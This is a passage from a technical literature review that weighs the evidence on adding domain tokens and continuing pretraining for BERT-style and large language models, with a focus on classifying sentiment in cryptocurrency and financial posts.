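More than half of the 13-point gain on Amazon reviews came from the penalty. On ChemProt, adding new tokens without the penalty did slightly worse than adding none. The penalty may also help in ways other than improving the new embeddings. Showing a model two versions of each text can make it more robust in general, and Hong and colleagues did not try a similar penalty with the old vocabulary. Their method also raised SciBERT's ACL-ARC score by 8 points. That would be surprising if the gains came mainly from joining words the tokenizer had split, because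 SciBERT's developers had already built its vocabulary from scientific papers.

The Amazon task is probably not sentiment classification either. Earlier work on domain adaptation used that dataset to predict whether readers found a review helpful, and 55.5 would be an oddly low score for predicting whether reviews are positive.

The news result looks fragile. The usual test set for HyperPartisan has 65 articles, so a gain of 4.8 points is about three articles. When Hong and colleagues set the number of new tokens by hand, they got 80.5 with 2,000 tokens and 84.9 with 3,000, against 89.3 with the 2,850 their program chose. Much of the 4.4-point gap between 2,850 and 3,000 tokens is probably chance, since the difference is only 150 tokens.

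Sachidananda and colleagues gave RoBERTa 10,000 new tokens for each of four domains and went straight to fine-tuning. The next table gives their scores, with the number of texts in each dataset:

| Task | Training texts | Test texts | RoBERTa | New tokens, mean | New tokens, mapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyperPartisan | 515 | 65 | 86.6 | 93.1 | 91.6 |
| ACL-ARC | 1,688 | 139 | 63.0 | 70.1 | 68.9 |
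| SciERC: relations in science | 3,219 | 974 | 77.3 | 81.4 | 81.2 |
| ChemProt | 4,169 | 3,469 | 81.9 | 83.6 | 83.1 |
| RCT: parts of medical abstracts | 18,040 | 30,135 | 87.2 | 87.5 | 87.6 |
| IMDB: sentiment of film reviews | 20,000 | 25,000 | 95.0 | 95.4 | 95.5 |

The gains shrink almost steadily from the top of the table to the bottom. New tokens may help most when there are few labelled texts. But the datasets with few training texts also have few test texts, so the large gains are less certain. On HyperPartisan, the scores of single runs with the mean had a standard deviation of 4.2 points.

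IMDB is the only sentiment task in the table, and its result is one of the most reliable. The gain of 0.4 points means roughly 100 more reviews classified correctly out of 25,000, with a standard deviation of 0.1 to 0.2 points between runs. The gain is probably real, but there was little room for a larger one, since RoBERTa already scored 95 and film reviews contain few words that it splits badly.

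A more recent experiment used both the old pieces and a new token. Krishnan, Wang and Kong (2025), in *Classifier Language Models*, searched the training texts for frequent token sequences and gave each sequence a new token with a random embedding. They inserted this token in front of the old pieces. Under this scheme, BERT would receive "bitcoin" as a new token followed by "bit", "##co" and "##in", so it could still use what it had learned about the pieces. The extra tokens increased processing time by only about 1%.

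Krishnan and colleagues added domain words to the vocabularies of four sizes of BERT and two small language models that generate text, Google's Gemma 2 and Microsoft's Phi-3.5. They combined this with a method that fine-tunes only the 5% to 20% of parameters that respond most to the task. For the smaller of Google's two original BERT models, the combination scored 0.012 to 0.019 higher in F1 than ordinary fine-tuning on four specialised tasks, and 0.002 lower on film reviews. To separate the effects of the two changes, they also trained every model with and without the new tokens. The tokens improved results on the specialised tasks under both fine-tuning methods, though less under ordinary fine-tuning, and made no noticeable difference on film reviews.

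Many of the new tokens for film reviews were openly positive or negative, such as "highly recommended", "must see" and "don't waste your time", so that last result should have shown a benefit if joining pieces made polarity easier to detect. The models had presumably already learned to process these phrases as separate words. Cryptocurrency slang is less familiar, so posts may behave more like the specialised tasks, but nobody in this line of work has tested that.

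Another risk is that a classifier can use an added token as a shortcut. The tokens chosen for HyperPartisan include "Motley Fool", "MarketWatch" and "Wall Street Journal", which indicate an article's source more than how partisan it is. A token for a coin could become the same kind of shortcut. If most labelled posts about one coin date from the month its price tripled, the model can learn during fine-tuning to treat the coin's name as positive. This can also happen when the name is split into ordinary pieces, but a token that occurs in no other word makes it easier.

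### Extending large language models

Developers of large models mostly extend vocabularies to serve more languages at lower cost. Liquid AI makes models for phones and laptops, and Smith and colleagues there doubled the vocabulary of one with 8.3 billion parameters from about 65,000 tokens to 128,000. They continued the old tokenizer's byte-pair merges on text in many languages. They then copied the embeddings of 63,151 old tokens and initialized each of 61,866 new tokens with the mean embedding of the old tokens that previously made it up.

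Before any further training, the average score on eight benchmarks fell from 44.7 to 38.9. Smith and colleagues then trained only the new rows on 600 billion tokens of text, which raised the average to 43.7. Training the whole model on another 400 billion tokens raised it to 48.3. They suggest that the gain over the original score may come from the additional training and not from the vocabulary. Even so, this is good evidence that a model can recover from a large extension if it is trained on enough text. The first round of training alone used almost 10 million tokens for every new row.

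Freezing the old rows in that round was essential. When Smith and colleagues let them change too, the share of programming problems solved fell from 43.9% to 1.8% and the model began to repeat itself, while its score on a standard multiple-choice test stayed at 61.3%. They think the old rows changed in ways that no longer suited the frozen layers. A sentiment classifier might be harmed less, because choosing among a few labels is closer to the multiple-choice test. For the same reason, good classification scores can hide serious damage to a model.

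The new tokenizer needs only about 1% fewer tokens for English text, and the larger table makes the model 6% to 9% slower at producing it. The benefits were in languages whose words the old vocabulary split into many small pieces. Vietnamese text, for instance, takes 2.6 times fewer tokens, and accuracy on a knowledge test in Vietnamese rose from 35.8% to 47.4%.

Continuing the merges doesn't always work. Many tokenizers first cut the text into chunks with a fixed rule, the pre-tokenizer, and merge only within a chunk. Chaudhary shows that the rule in Llama 3 and Qwen3 allows only letters in a word. Unicode, the standard list of characters, classes Nepali vowel signs as marks, not letters, so the rule cuts Nepali words at each one. The first 1,000 new merges lowered Llama 3's ratio of Nepali to English tokens from 2.58 to 2.32, but the next 63,000 lowered it only to 2.20, because 2.19 is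 the lowest the rule permits. After Chaudhary changed the rule to accept the marks, 32,000 merges brought the ratio to 1.01. However, continued pretraining without new tokens gave the best predictions of Nepali.

English words have no such marks, so merges can build "hodl" or "bitcoin". But the same rule also separates letters from digits. "Web3", a name for online services built on blockchains, reaches the merging step as "web" and "3", which merges cannot join. Registering "web3" as an added token would work, because the tokenizer looks for added tokens before it applies the rule.

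Mehta and colleagues question choosing new tokens by frequency. They add a word only if the model can already rebuild it from its pieces, which they check with the kind of repetition prompt Kaplan and colleagues used. In five languages whose words Qwen3 splits into many pieces, this gave a better balance between shorter token sequences and accuracy than adding the most frequent sequences. It did so even when the new rows started from the plain mean, so the choice of words matters separately from their starting values. Results again changed little for English and other well-covered languages in the Latin alphabet.

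This method selects words that the model already represents well, for which a new token mainly saves computing time. If the model can't rebuild "rugpull", the method leaves it in pieces, though that kind of word is the most likely to cause a sentiment error. Mehta and colleagues have a sound reason for choosing words this way, since they need the rebuilt word to set the new token's starting values. But their results therefore support adding words as a way to save computing time, and provide little evidence on whether it helps with words the model represents poorly.

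### The criticism that extension is ad hoc

In a position paper from January 2026, Alqahtani and colleagues call vocabulary extension a common but ad hoc remedy. They write that researchers have a limited understanding of when it helps, and that it often yields "short-term gains that fail to generalize". They want fixed procedures for choosing tokens, setting their starting values and staging the training. Where extension is necessary, they favour adding perhaps 5,000 to 10,000 tokens over much larger additions. They report no experiments of their own, so their criticism depends on other people's results.

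It seems fair to call the classification studies "ad hoc". Hong, Sachidananda and Krishnan and their colleagues each chose tokens in a different way, and none of them tested their choice against the others'. The number of tokens is no better justified, since 500 new tokens did as well as 3,000 on Amazon reviews. The work on large models is more systematic, and Smith and colleagues explain and test most of their steps, but their method assumes a trillion tokens of training text.

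The claim about generalisation is harder to judge, because the classification studies hardly test it. They train and test on texts from the same dataset, so tokens that are frequent in the training texts are also frequent in the test texts. Cryptocurrency posts would be a harder test. A vocabulary chosen in 2021 would include tokens for that year's coins and jokes, many of which had dropped out of use two years later, and it would still split the names that replaced them. Comparing classifiers with the extended and original vocabularies on posts from a later year would show how long the gains last.

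The evidence on sentiment classification is thin so far, and the effects are small. Adding domain words gained 0.4 points on one collection of film reviews and made no noticeable difference on another. Neither collection has many badly split words, so the gain on forum posts could be larger. For English posts, a researcher could reasonably add a short list of frequent whole words, start each word's embedding from the mean of its pieces' embeddings, and switch on whole-word matching. Keeping the old pieces next to the new tokens, as Krishnan and colleagues do, would limit the harm if the new embeddings are poorly trained.

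## Continued pretraining, with and without a new vocabulary

Continued pretraining keeps the model's original vocabulary. Researchers take BERT as Google released it, run the same fill-in-the-blank training on unlabelled text from the domain, and then fine-tune the model on labelled examples. The tokenizer still splits "bitcoin" into "bit", "##co" and "##in", but the model gets many more chances to learn what those pieces mean together. CryptoBERT and LedgerBERT, two models for cryptocurrency text, were both trained this way.

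### How a split word can improve without a new split

Suppose the training program hides "dipped" in the post "bitcoin dipped below support again". The model has to predict the hidden word from the remaining tokens, including the three pieces of "bitcoin". It will predict better if it treats those pieces as something with a price than as a small amount of something. Each wrong prediction leads to small adjustments throughout the model, and over thousands of posts the layers can learn to turn the three pieces into a vector that works like the name of a coin. Most of this learning has to happen in the layers rather than the embedding table, because the embedding of "bit" also has to work in "a bit late".

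This fits the theory that BERT stores the meanings of frequent words but has to compute those of rare ones. Continued pretraining makes a rare word frequent, so the model can store a meaning for its pieces, even if they look odd.

How much the model learns depends on which tokens the training hides. BERT's original training hid individual tokens, so it could hide "##co" in "bitcoin" and leave "bit" and "##in" visible, and the model could fill the gap from spelling alone. Whole-word masking hides all the pieces of a word together, so the model has to use the rest of the sentence. In *Domain-Specific Language Model Pretraining for Biomedical Natural Language Processing*, Gu, Tinn and colleagues (2020) tested both methods while continuing BERT's pretraining on medical abstracts. Whole-word masking raised the overall score on 13 biomedical datasets from 79.2 to 80.0, with the vocabulary unchanged.

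BioBERT, an early biomedical version of BERT, also kept BERT's original vocabulary. *BioBERT* (2019) explains that this keeps the model compatible with BERT, and that the original pieces can still represent new words once training has adapted them to the domain.

"Bullish" and "bearish" both fit the gap in "I am ___ on ethereum", so continued pretraining, which has the model predict hidden words, teaches it that the two are related, but less clearly that they are opposites. The model may still have to learn from fine-tuning which word is positive and which is negative. As with adding tokens, a better score after continued pretraining doesn't show that splitting was the original problem.

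### Text, computing time and forgetting

The method needs enough text for words to recur in different sentences. In *Wiki to Automotive* (2021), Nayak and Timmapathini continued pretraining on just 685 sentences from technical documents about cars, then trained the model to label terms such as components and signals. The average F1 score rose from 76.0 to 78.5 with BERT and from 82.2 to 82.3 with SciBERT, a version of BERT for scientific text. They consider these gains negligible and suspect that the model had too little repetition to learn from, since each word that BERT's tokenizer split occurred only about two to four times in the collection. A cryptocurrency forum would provide thousands of sentences with "bitcoin", but perhaps only a handful with the name of a new coin.

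The benefit also depends on how many labelled examples are available. In *How Far is Too Far?*, Kayal, Rakhlin and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned BERT to sort Amazon products into categories. They measured how foreign each product description was by hiding its nouns and checking whether BERT's five best guesses for each included the right word. With about 2,500 training examples, F1 was 0.46 for the most familiar descriptions and 0.33 for the most foreign. With 250,000 examples, the scores were 0.81 and 0.74.

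Kayal and colleagues then continued BERT's pretraining on the less familiar descriptions, fine-tuned it on the familiar ones and tested it on the most foreign. The extra pretraining raised F1 from 0.54 to 0.56 with about 62,500 labelled examples and from 0.65 to 0.66 with four times as many. Even the smaller training set is far larger than most sets of hand-labelled financial sentences, so the gain could be bigger for cryptocurrency posts. Their measure of foreignness probably reflects word splitting as well as unfamiliarity, because BERT guesses only single tokens and could never guess a noun that its tokenizer splits.

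Continued pretraining takes much more computing time than fine-tuning, especially for large models. *Learning Faster with Better Tokens* (Balde, Roy and colleagues, 2026) cites two medical examples. BioMistral, with 7 billion parameters, took 20 hours on 32 high-end graphics processors. Meditron, with 70 billion, took 332 hours on 128 of them, or about 42,500 processor-hours.

The model can also lose abilities it had before, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. ClinicalBERT, which is BioBERT trained further on hospital notes, may be an example. When Gu and colleagues tested both models on tasks drawn mostly from biomedical papers, ClinicalBERT did worse on 12 of 13 datasets, and its overall score was 77.3 against BioBERT's 80.3. Some of that gap may predate the training on hospital notes, because BioBERT has two versions. Gu and colleagues tested the better one, and ClinicalBERT may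 have started from the other. A classifier that reads only cryptocurrency posts can get worse at other kinds of text without harm, but it must still handle ordinary English well, because words like "fell" and "but" often decide the polarity of a post.

### FinBERT with two vocabularies

*FinBERT* (Yang, Uy and Huang, 2020) provides the most useful comparison for financial sentiment. It describes two models trained on 4.9 billion tokens of company reports, analyst reports and earnings call transcripts. One kept BERT's vocabulary, and the other used a new financial vocabulary of about the same size. The two vocabularies share only 41% of their tokens.

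Yang and colleagues fine-tuned these models and plain BERT on three sets of labelled sentences. PhraseBank comes from financial news and AnalystTone from analyst reports. FiQA contains news statements and microblog messages, so it is the closest of the three to cryptocurrency posts. The researchers split each dataset at random ten times, using 90% for training and 10% for testing, and averaged the results. The table gives accuracy in percent for the models that ignore capitals, and the gains in percentage points.

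| Dataset | Sentences | Plain BERT | Financial text, old vocabulary | Financial text, new vocabulary | Gain from continued pretraining | Further gain with new vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhraseBank | 4,840 | 83.5 | 87.0 | 87.2 | 3.5 | 0.2 |
| FiQA | 1,111 | 73.0 | 79.6 | 84.4 | 6.6 | 4.8 |
| AnalystTone | 10,000 | 85.0 | 88.0 | 88.7 | 3.0 | 0.7 |

Continued pretraining with the old vocabulary accounts for 95% of the total gain on PhraseBank, 81% on AnalystTone and 58% on FiQA. Yang and colleagues conclude that a domain vocabulary helps, but that most of the benefit comes from training on financial text.

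FiQA is the most important exception here. Each of its test sets has only about 111 sentences, so the 4.8-point gain amounts to roughly five sentences, and the ten random splits reuse the same small collection. Still, the gain is probably not an accident of one training run, since the models that distinguish capitals gained 4.7 points. Yang and colleagues also trained such models on each type of document separately, and the new vocabulary added 5.9 points with company reports, 4.7 with call transcripts and 5.2 with analyst reports.

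Whether the vocabulary caused this gain is much less certain. The model with the old vocabulary started from BERT's weights and trained on financial text for 250,000 iterations, while the one with the new vocabulary started from random weights and trained for a million. The new-vocabulary model therefore processed about four times as much financial text, counting repeats, which may explain some of the 4.8 points. But it never had BERT's training on books and Wikipedia, which could have held it back.

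That missing general training may not matter much. El Boukkouri, Ferret and colleagues (2022), in *Re-train or train from scratch?*, trained BERT models from scratch on different mixtures of general and medical text. The initial mixture affected performance only weakly once the models were further pretrained on medical text. If the same is true in finance, the extra iterations are the more serious problem with the comparison. Training a model with each vocabulary from random weights, for the same number of iterations, would have removed both problems.

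FiQA may have gained most partly because it is small. It has only about 1,000 sentences for fine-tuning, compared with about 4,400 for PhraseBank and 9,000 for AnalystTone, and experiments that added tokens to RoBERTa also found the largest gains on small datasets. The gain is less likely to come from keeping slang words whole, because the new vocabulary was built from formal documents and probably contains little of the slang in microblog messages.

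### The other FinBERT

Araci's master's thesis, *FinBERT* (University of Amsterdam, 2019), presents a second model with the same name. Araci continued BERT's pretraining on 46,143 Reuters news articles and kept BERT's vocabulary. In a paper, "FinBERT" may therefore refer to a model that splits words as BERT does or to one with a financial vocabulary.

Araci also tested on PhraseBank, but found hardly any benefit from the extra training. Accuracy rose from 85% to 86%, and macro F1 stayed at 0.84. Araci considered the difference too small to show that continued pretraining helps, and suggested that BERT was already too good at this dataset to improve much. Plain BERT reached 96% on sentences where all the annotators agreed. Another reason may be the small amount of text. The Reuters articles contain 29 million words, less than 1% of what Yang and colleagues used.

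Plain BERT scored 85% on PhraseBank in Araci's tests and 83.5% in Yang and colleagues'. The studies split the data and fine-tuned the model differently, which seems to have affected the scores more than the new vocabulary, which changed them by 0.2 points.

Araci's fine-tuning experiments support this. BERT can forget what it learned in pretraining while it adapts to a few thousand labelled sentences, so Araci tried three precautions. The learning rate rose and then fell. Training began with only the classification layer and gradually included the layers below it. Each layer learned at 0.85 times the rate of the layer above. Accuracy was 83% without these precautions and 86% with all three, a gain almost as large as Yang and colleagues got from billions of tokens of financial text.

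The reduced learning rates would be a problem for anyone who also adds tokens to the vocabulary. The learning rate of the lowest of BERT's twelve layers is 0.85¹¹, or about 17%, of the top layer's. If the embedding table below it has an even lower rate, the embedding for a new token such as "rugpull" will barely change during fine-tuning, so it would need to be trained beforehand on unlabelled posts.

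### Scientific and biomedical models

A new vocabulary is more likely to matter for scientific and medical text, because it contains so many long technical terms. Beltagy, Lo and Cohan (2019) trained SciBERT on 1.14 million scientific papers, with a vocabulary built from the same papers. Gu and colleagues trained PubMedBERT the same way on 14 million medical abstracts. BERT's tokenizer splits "naloxone", a drug that reverses opioid overdoses, into "na", "##lo", "##xon" and "##e", and it splits "acetyltransferase" into seven pieces. PubMedBERT has a single token for each word. Gu and colleagues argue that BERT has to use part of its capacity and training to piece such terms together.

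Both teams also continued BERT's pretraining on their domain text with the old vocabulary, so their gains can be divided the same way as FinBERT's. The table shows average scores across each team's tasks.

| Study | Plain BERT | Domain text, old vocabulary | Domain text, new vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beltagy and colleagues | 77.2 | 78.7 | 79.3 |
| Gu and colleagues, hiding single tokens | 76.1 | 79.2 | 79.6 |
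| Gu and colleagues, hiding whole words | 76.1 | 80.0 | 81.2 |

The domain text again contributed more than the vocabulary in every row. For SciBERT, the new vocabulary added 0.8 points on biomedical tasks, 0.6 on computer science tasks and 0.1 on tasks covering many fields. Beltagy and colleagues also think the scientific text helped most. Both comparisons have the same flaw as FinBERT's, because the models with new vocabularies started from random weights while the others started from BERT.

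The 1.2-point gain in the last row overstates the improvement, because more than three-quarters of it comes from a single question-answering dataset, BioASQ, which has only 140 test questions. Accuracy on BioASQ rose from 76.4% to 87.6%. This has a large effect on the overall score because Gu and colleagues first average the scores within each of six types of task and then average the six results.

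Some of that rise may come from cutting off less text. BERT can process at most 512 tokens at a time, and Gu and colleagues cut off anything beyond that. An average BioASQ question with its reference text takes 702 tokens in the old vocabulary and 541 in the new one, so the model with the old vocabulary loses more text. Truncation can't be the whole explanation, because BioBERT reached 84.1% with the old vocabulary. Forum posts are usually far too short for truncation to matter.

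Gu and colleagues also trained a model with the medical vocabulary on Wikipedia and books first and then on medical abstracts, as BioBERT's developers had done with the old vocabulary. It scored 80.0 overall, slightly below BioBERT's 80.3. The two question-answering datasets again explain why this result differs from the gain in the table. Without them, the new vocabulary raises the average by about 0.3 points in the comparison that hides whole words and by about 0.7 in the comparison with BioBERT. These gains and SciBERT's 0.6 suggest that a domain vocabulary adds roughly half a point on technical text, though none of these comparisons changed the vocabulary alone.

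The biomedical task most like sentiment classification is identifying which features of cancer an abstract discusses. The new vocabulary raised the score on this task from 81.7 to 82.3 when training hid whole words, but lowered it from 81.8 to 80.4 when training hid single tokens. The test set has only 371 texts, so these small differences could easily be chance.

### When a bad split does little harm

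Jiménez Gutiérrez, Sun and Su (2023), in *Biomedical Language Models are Robust to Sub-optimal Tokenization*, ran the controlled comparison that the FinBERT study lacks. They pretrained two models in the same way on the same 4 billion words of biomedical text. One used PubMedBERT's vocabulary. The other, BioVocabBERT, used a vocabulary designed to split terms into meaningful parts, such as "nephr" for kidney and "ectomy" for surgical removal. On a reference list of biomedical words, PubMedBERT's splits scored 19 out of 100 for agreement with the correct parts, and BioVocabBERT's scored 49.

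The much better splits barely changed how well the models found the names of diseases, chemicals and genes in text. The table shows F1 scores after fine-tuning on the full training sets.

| Dataset | PubMedBERT's vocabulary | BioVocabBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Diseases (NCBI) | 87.1 | 86.7 |
| Diseases (BC5CDR) | 84.7 | 85.2 |
| Chemicals (BC5CDR) | 93.0 | 93.4 |
| Genes (JNLPBA) | 78.2 | 78.9 |
| Genes (BC2GM) | 83.4 | 83.5 |

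BioVocabBERT's average advantage is 0.3 points, and many of the differences are no larger than those between repeated runs. The average advantage was 0.4 points with only 1,000 training examples and 0.8 with 500. Those two figures come from development data instead of the final test sets, so the trend is only suggestive. It resembles the result for paper titles, where better splits helped BERT mainly when it had few labelled examples.

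Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues also examined how their model with PubMedBERT's vocabulary represents "neuromodulation", which its tokenizer splits into "neuromod" and "ulation". When they averaged the embeddings of the pieces, the nearest neighbours included "immunomodulation", which shares the ending but concerns the immune system. When they used the final vector of the classification token, the neighbours instead included "neuroexcitation" and "neuroregulation". The tokenizer splits those words differently, so the layers had recovered the meaning of "neuro" from the longer piece "neuromod". A sentiment classifier uses the same final vector to choose its label.

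These results are compatible with the gains of SciBERT and PubMedBERT. Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues compared two models with different biomedical vocabularies, each pretrained from the start with its own splits. Their results show that a model can adapt to clumsy splits if it sees them often enough in text from the domain. SciBERT and PubMedBERT replace a general vocabulary with one that keeps many common technical terms whole, and they were also trained differently. Their gains are small enough to fit the word "robust", which means that bad splits reduce performance only slightly.

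The result is limited because BioVocabBERT's vocabulary is almost three times as large as PubMedBERT's, which may have affected its score, and its splits are still far from perfect. The tests also involve names rather than polarity. They provide little evidence about plain BERT, which saw few of these terms in pretraining and so had little chance to adapt to their pieces.

The best approach may depend on how unusual the text is. In *The Word and the Way*, He, Frei and Schmitt (2026) trained German medical models on 1.8 billion words in three ways: continuing from a general model, starting from scratch with the general vocabulary, and starting from scratch with a medical one. Training from scratch worked well for highly specialised clinical text, while continued pretraining suited medical text written in more ordinary language. Most cryptocurrency posts are ordinary English with some unusual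 words, so continued pretraining probably suits them too. A researcher is also unlikely to have billions of words of such posts for training from scratch.

### New vocabularies for large language models

A developer can also replace a large model's whole tokenizer and then continue pretraining. Dagan, Synnaeve and Rozière (2024), in *Getting the most out of your tokenizer for pre-training and domain adaptation*, did this with models that write code. They gave a 1.5-billion-parameter model new tokenizers and trained it on up to 500 billion tokens. After 5 billion tokens, a model with a new tokenizer did much worse than one that kept the original, but after 50 billion the difference had almost disappeared.

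Even after training on 500 billion tokens, the model did not write clearly better code with a new tokenizer. In one test, it solved 20.5% of the problems at the first attempt with its original tokenizer and between 18.0% and 21.1% with the new ones. The tokenizer that needed the fewest tokens scored lowest, and it had no rule to stop it from merging text across spaces and punctuation. Increasing the vocabulary from 32,000 to 256,000 tokens barely changed the score. A better tokenizer mainly let the model work faster and fit more code into its input. Yang and colleagues' entire financial collection is about the size of the training set that proved too small here, so replacing a large model's tokenizer for cryptocurrency posts looks like a poor choice.

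Balde and colleagues made a smaller change to two models, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 with 7 billion. They chose 10,000 frequent medical or legal tokens for each. Some took the place of existing tokens that the models had hardly trained on or could never use, so the vocabulary grew by fewer than 10,000. They then continued pretraining the modified models on 100 million tokens of text from the domain, and trained the original models on the same text for comparison.

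The models with adapted vocabularies reached their best performance 35% to 55% sooner than those given continued pretraining alone. Llama needed 3,500 training steps instead of 7,500 for medical text, and 6,500 instead of 10,000 for legal text. Full training on one processor took 6.5 to 8.5 hours instead of 10.5 to 12.5.

The quality of the summaries improved less consistently. Balde and colleagues asked the models to summarise medical case reports and Indian court judgments, and scored how closely the wording and meaning matched reference summaries written by people. They tested three groups of documents, one chosen at random, one in which the documents had unusually many split words, and one in which the reference summaries did. Across both models, the adapted vocabulary scored higher than continued pretraining alone in 11 of 12 medical comparisons, but in only 4 of 12 legal ones. Most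 differences were below one point. With the adapted vocabulary, Qwen scored 1.1 to 1.6 points lower in all six of its legal comparisons.

Balde and colleagues attribute the difference between the domains to how badly the original vocabularies fit them. The tokenizers split about 12% of the words in randomly chosen medical reports, but only about 5% in court judgments. The explanation is plausible, and they also report larger average improvements for the groups with many split words than for random documents. But the medical results show no such clear pattern when the comparison is with continued pretraining alone. For Llama, the gain in similarity of meaning was 0.4 points on random reports, 0.3 on reports with many split words and 0.2 on reports whose reference summaries had many. The evidence for a link with poor fit therefore comes mainly from comparing two domains, which also differ in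 other ways. For instance, the court judgments are about six times as long as the medical reports.

The time savings in this study are the result most likely to carry over to classification, because they arise before the model is adapted to a particular task. The higher summary scores may not carry over, because a model that writes a summary has to predict every piece of a split word, while a classifier only takes the pieces as input.

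Anyone considering a new vocabulary for cryptocurrency posts could first measure what share of the words the model's tokenizer splits. If the share is close to the 5% found in court judgments, this study gives little reason to expect new tokens to improve the labels. A higher share would make a new vocabulary more worthwhile to test, provided that the test included a model with the old vocabulary and the same continued pretraining.

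## Classifiers compared on cryptocurrency and trading posts

To test their explanation for BERT's trouble with cryptocurrency posts, Ider and Lessmann trained BERT with and without tokens for words such as "bitcoin". The version with the tokens labelled more texts correctly. Ider's *Cryptocurrency Return Prediction Using Investor Sentiment Extracted by BERT-Based Classifiers* (2022), a master's thesis at Humboldt University of Berlin and an earlier version of their paper, shows that the test was small. Other studies have compared classifiers on far more trading posts, but they mostly changed something other than how words were split.

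### Training on labels from other models

Ider used news articles, tweets and Reddit posts about Bitcoin and Ethereum from August 2019 to July 2021. The news came from the specialist sites CoinDesk and CoinTelegraph. To avoid spam and advertising, Ider kept only tweets and Reddit posts with enough likes, retweets or comments. The collection therefore probably contains less slang than an ordinary forum.

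Ider had no large set of hand-labelled cryptocurrency texts and no time to make one, so the classifiers were trained on weak labels from two other models, Araci's FinBERT and the language model BART. BART can sort texts into categories it has never trained on. It rated how well the statements "This text is positive", "This text is neutral" and "This text is negative" fitted each text, and the best fit became the label. Ider discarded every text on which the two models disagreed, then cut the rest to 6,022, balanced by label, source and currency.

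Ider first tried weak labels on PhraseBank, which has experts' labels for comparison. BART's labels matched the experts' on 79.0% of the sentences. On the 970 test sentences, a BERT model fine-tuned on BART's labels scored 78.9%, against 82.2% for FinBERT, which was trained on the experts' labels. The model trained on weak labels therefore scored about three points lower on financial news. The gap may be larger on cryptocurrency texts, which neither model was built for.

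Weak labels also make it harder to test the effects of splitting. FinBERT has BERT's vocabulary, so it splits "bitcoin" in the same way. If splitting causes FinBERT to make errors, some of them are in the training labels, and a classifier with better tokens would still learn them. Keeping only the texts on which BART agrees with FinBERT removes some of these errors, but it also removes difficult texts, perhaps including those where a cryptocurrency word determines the sentiment.

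### Three versions of BERT

Ider fine-tuned three classifiers on the 6,022 texts. Fine-tuning could change only the final classification layer in BERT-Frozen, but every layer in BERT-Unfrozen. BERT-Context was the same as BERT-Unfrozen except for twelve added tokens: "btc", "bitcoin", "eth", "ethereum", "crypto", "cryptocurrency", "blockchain", "defi", "nft", "binance", "bullish" and "bearish".

Ider picked these words by hand from the most common ones missing from BERT's vocabulary. Each occurs between 50 and 1,000 times in the training texts. Their embeddings started from random values, and Ider kept the list short because too many random embeddings could make the classifier worse.

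The table gives the results on hand-labelled texts. Ider calculated F1 from the average precision and average recall, so it differs slightly from the macro F1 in most other studies.

| Classifier | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| BART, no fine-tuning | 0.587 | 0.634 |
| FinBERT | 0.580 | 0.577 |
| BERT-Frozen | 0.517 | 0.552 |
| BERT-Unfrozen | 0.580 | 0.600 |
| BERT-Context | 0.611 | 0.620 |
| Four models voting | 0.700 | 0.696 |

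BERT-Context beat BERT-Unfrozen by 3.1 percentage points. Ider had expected this because BERT-Context is the only one of the three that receives some cryptocurrency words whole. The result agrees with an earlier study by Nasekin and Chen, which, according to Ider, found that domain tokens improved a BERT classifier on StockTwits posts.

Other changes had larger effects. Training all the layers added 6.3 points. A vote among BART, FinBERT, BERT-Unfrozen and BERT-Context scored 8.9 points higher than BERT-Context alone, but Ider chose this combination after comparing several, so the gain is probably overstated. BART had a higher F1 than BERT-Context without any training on these texts. Half of the test texts were positive, so labelling every text positive would have scored about 50%, almost as much as BERT-Frozen.

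### A gain of 17 texts

The hand-labelled test set has 540 texts. An economics PhD candidate, an economics graduate and Ider each labelled every text, and the majority label was used. All three agreed on 78% of the texts. They each chose a different label for one tweet, whose writer blamed Ethereum for dragging the market down and expected Bitcoin to break free.

BERT-Context labelled about 330 texts correctly and BERT-Unfrozen about 313, a difference of 17. For a single classifier, the 95% margin of error is

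1.96 × √(accuracy × (1 − accuracy) / number of texts) = 1.96 × √(0.611 × 0.389 / 540) = 0.041

or about 4 points in either direction. For two classifiers tested on the same texts, the margin depends on how many texts exactly one of them got right. If that number is *d*, the margin for the difference is roughly 1.96 × √*d* texts. A gain of 17 is outside the margin only if *d* is 75 or less.

The way Ider chose the texts makes such a low number unlikely. All the models agreed on a third of the test set, and BERT-Context disagreed with the weak label on another third. The three versions of BERT gave different labels to the remaining 180 texts. If this means that each text got three different labels, exactly one version was right on each. Even if BERT-Frozen, the weakest, was right on half of the 180, exactly one of the other two was right on each of the remaining 90. The margin would then be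 about 19 texts, so the gain could easily be chance. Random variation between training runs adds to the uncertainty.

Accuracy on a test set full of disagreements is also a poor guide to performance on ordinary posts. It may even understate BERT-Context's advantage, because Ider picked texts where BERT-Context disagreed with the weak label, and BERT-Context was wrong on every such text where the label was right. Ider did not pick texts this way for BERT-Unfrozen.

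According to the thesis, the classifiers had not seen the test texts before, but according to the later paper, the texts came from the validation set, which Ider and Lessmann also used to train the final models. The thesis itself refers to the "weak labels it trained on" when it describes the texts on which BERT-Context disagreed, which fits the paper's account. If the paper is correct, both classifiers had already learned weak labels for the test texts, so their scores don't measure how well they handle new posts.

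### What the twelve tokens could have changed

Even if the gain is real, it may not come from avoiding a misleading split of "bitcoin". Two of the twelve tokens, "bullish" and "bearish", express sentiment themselves. Giving them their own embeddings could directly influence the label, while a token for "bitcoin" mostly indicates the post's topic. Training a version without these two tokens would show whether the names of coins contribute anything, but Ider did not do this.

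If Ider left whole-word matching off, some of the added tokens would have split ordinary words. For example, "eth" would have split "whether", and "defi" would have split "definitely" and "deficit". Whole-word matching might have improved the results, so the reported gain could understate how much well-chosen tokens can help.

One tweet mentioned bad news in the world, then reported "clear bullish divergences" for Bitcoin and Ethereum. BERT-Context was the only single model to label it positive. Ider suggests that the other models failed because they could not process "Bitcoin", "Ethereum" and "bullish" as words, but the words "bad news" near the beginning could also have caused the errors.

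Another tweet reported that the dollar had fallen to 1/39,700 of a bitcoin. All three people labelled it positive, but all the models labelled it negative, including BERT-Context, which received "bitcoin" as a single token. Labelling the tweet correctly requires inferring that a falling dollar means a rising bitcoin price. Ider also found that the models tended to fail on sarcasm and on posts that praised one currency and criticised the other.

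### CryptoBERT and a much larger test

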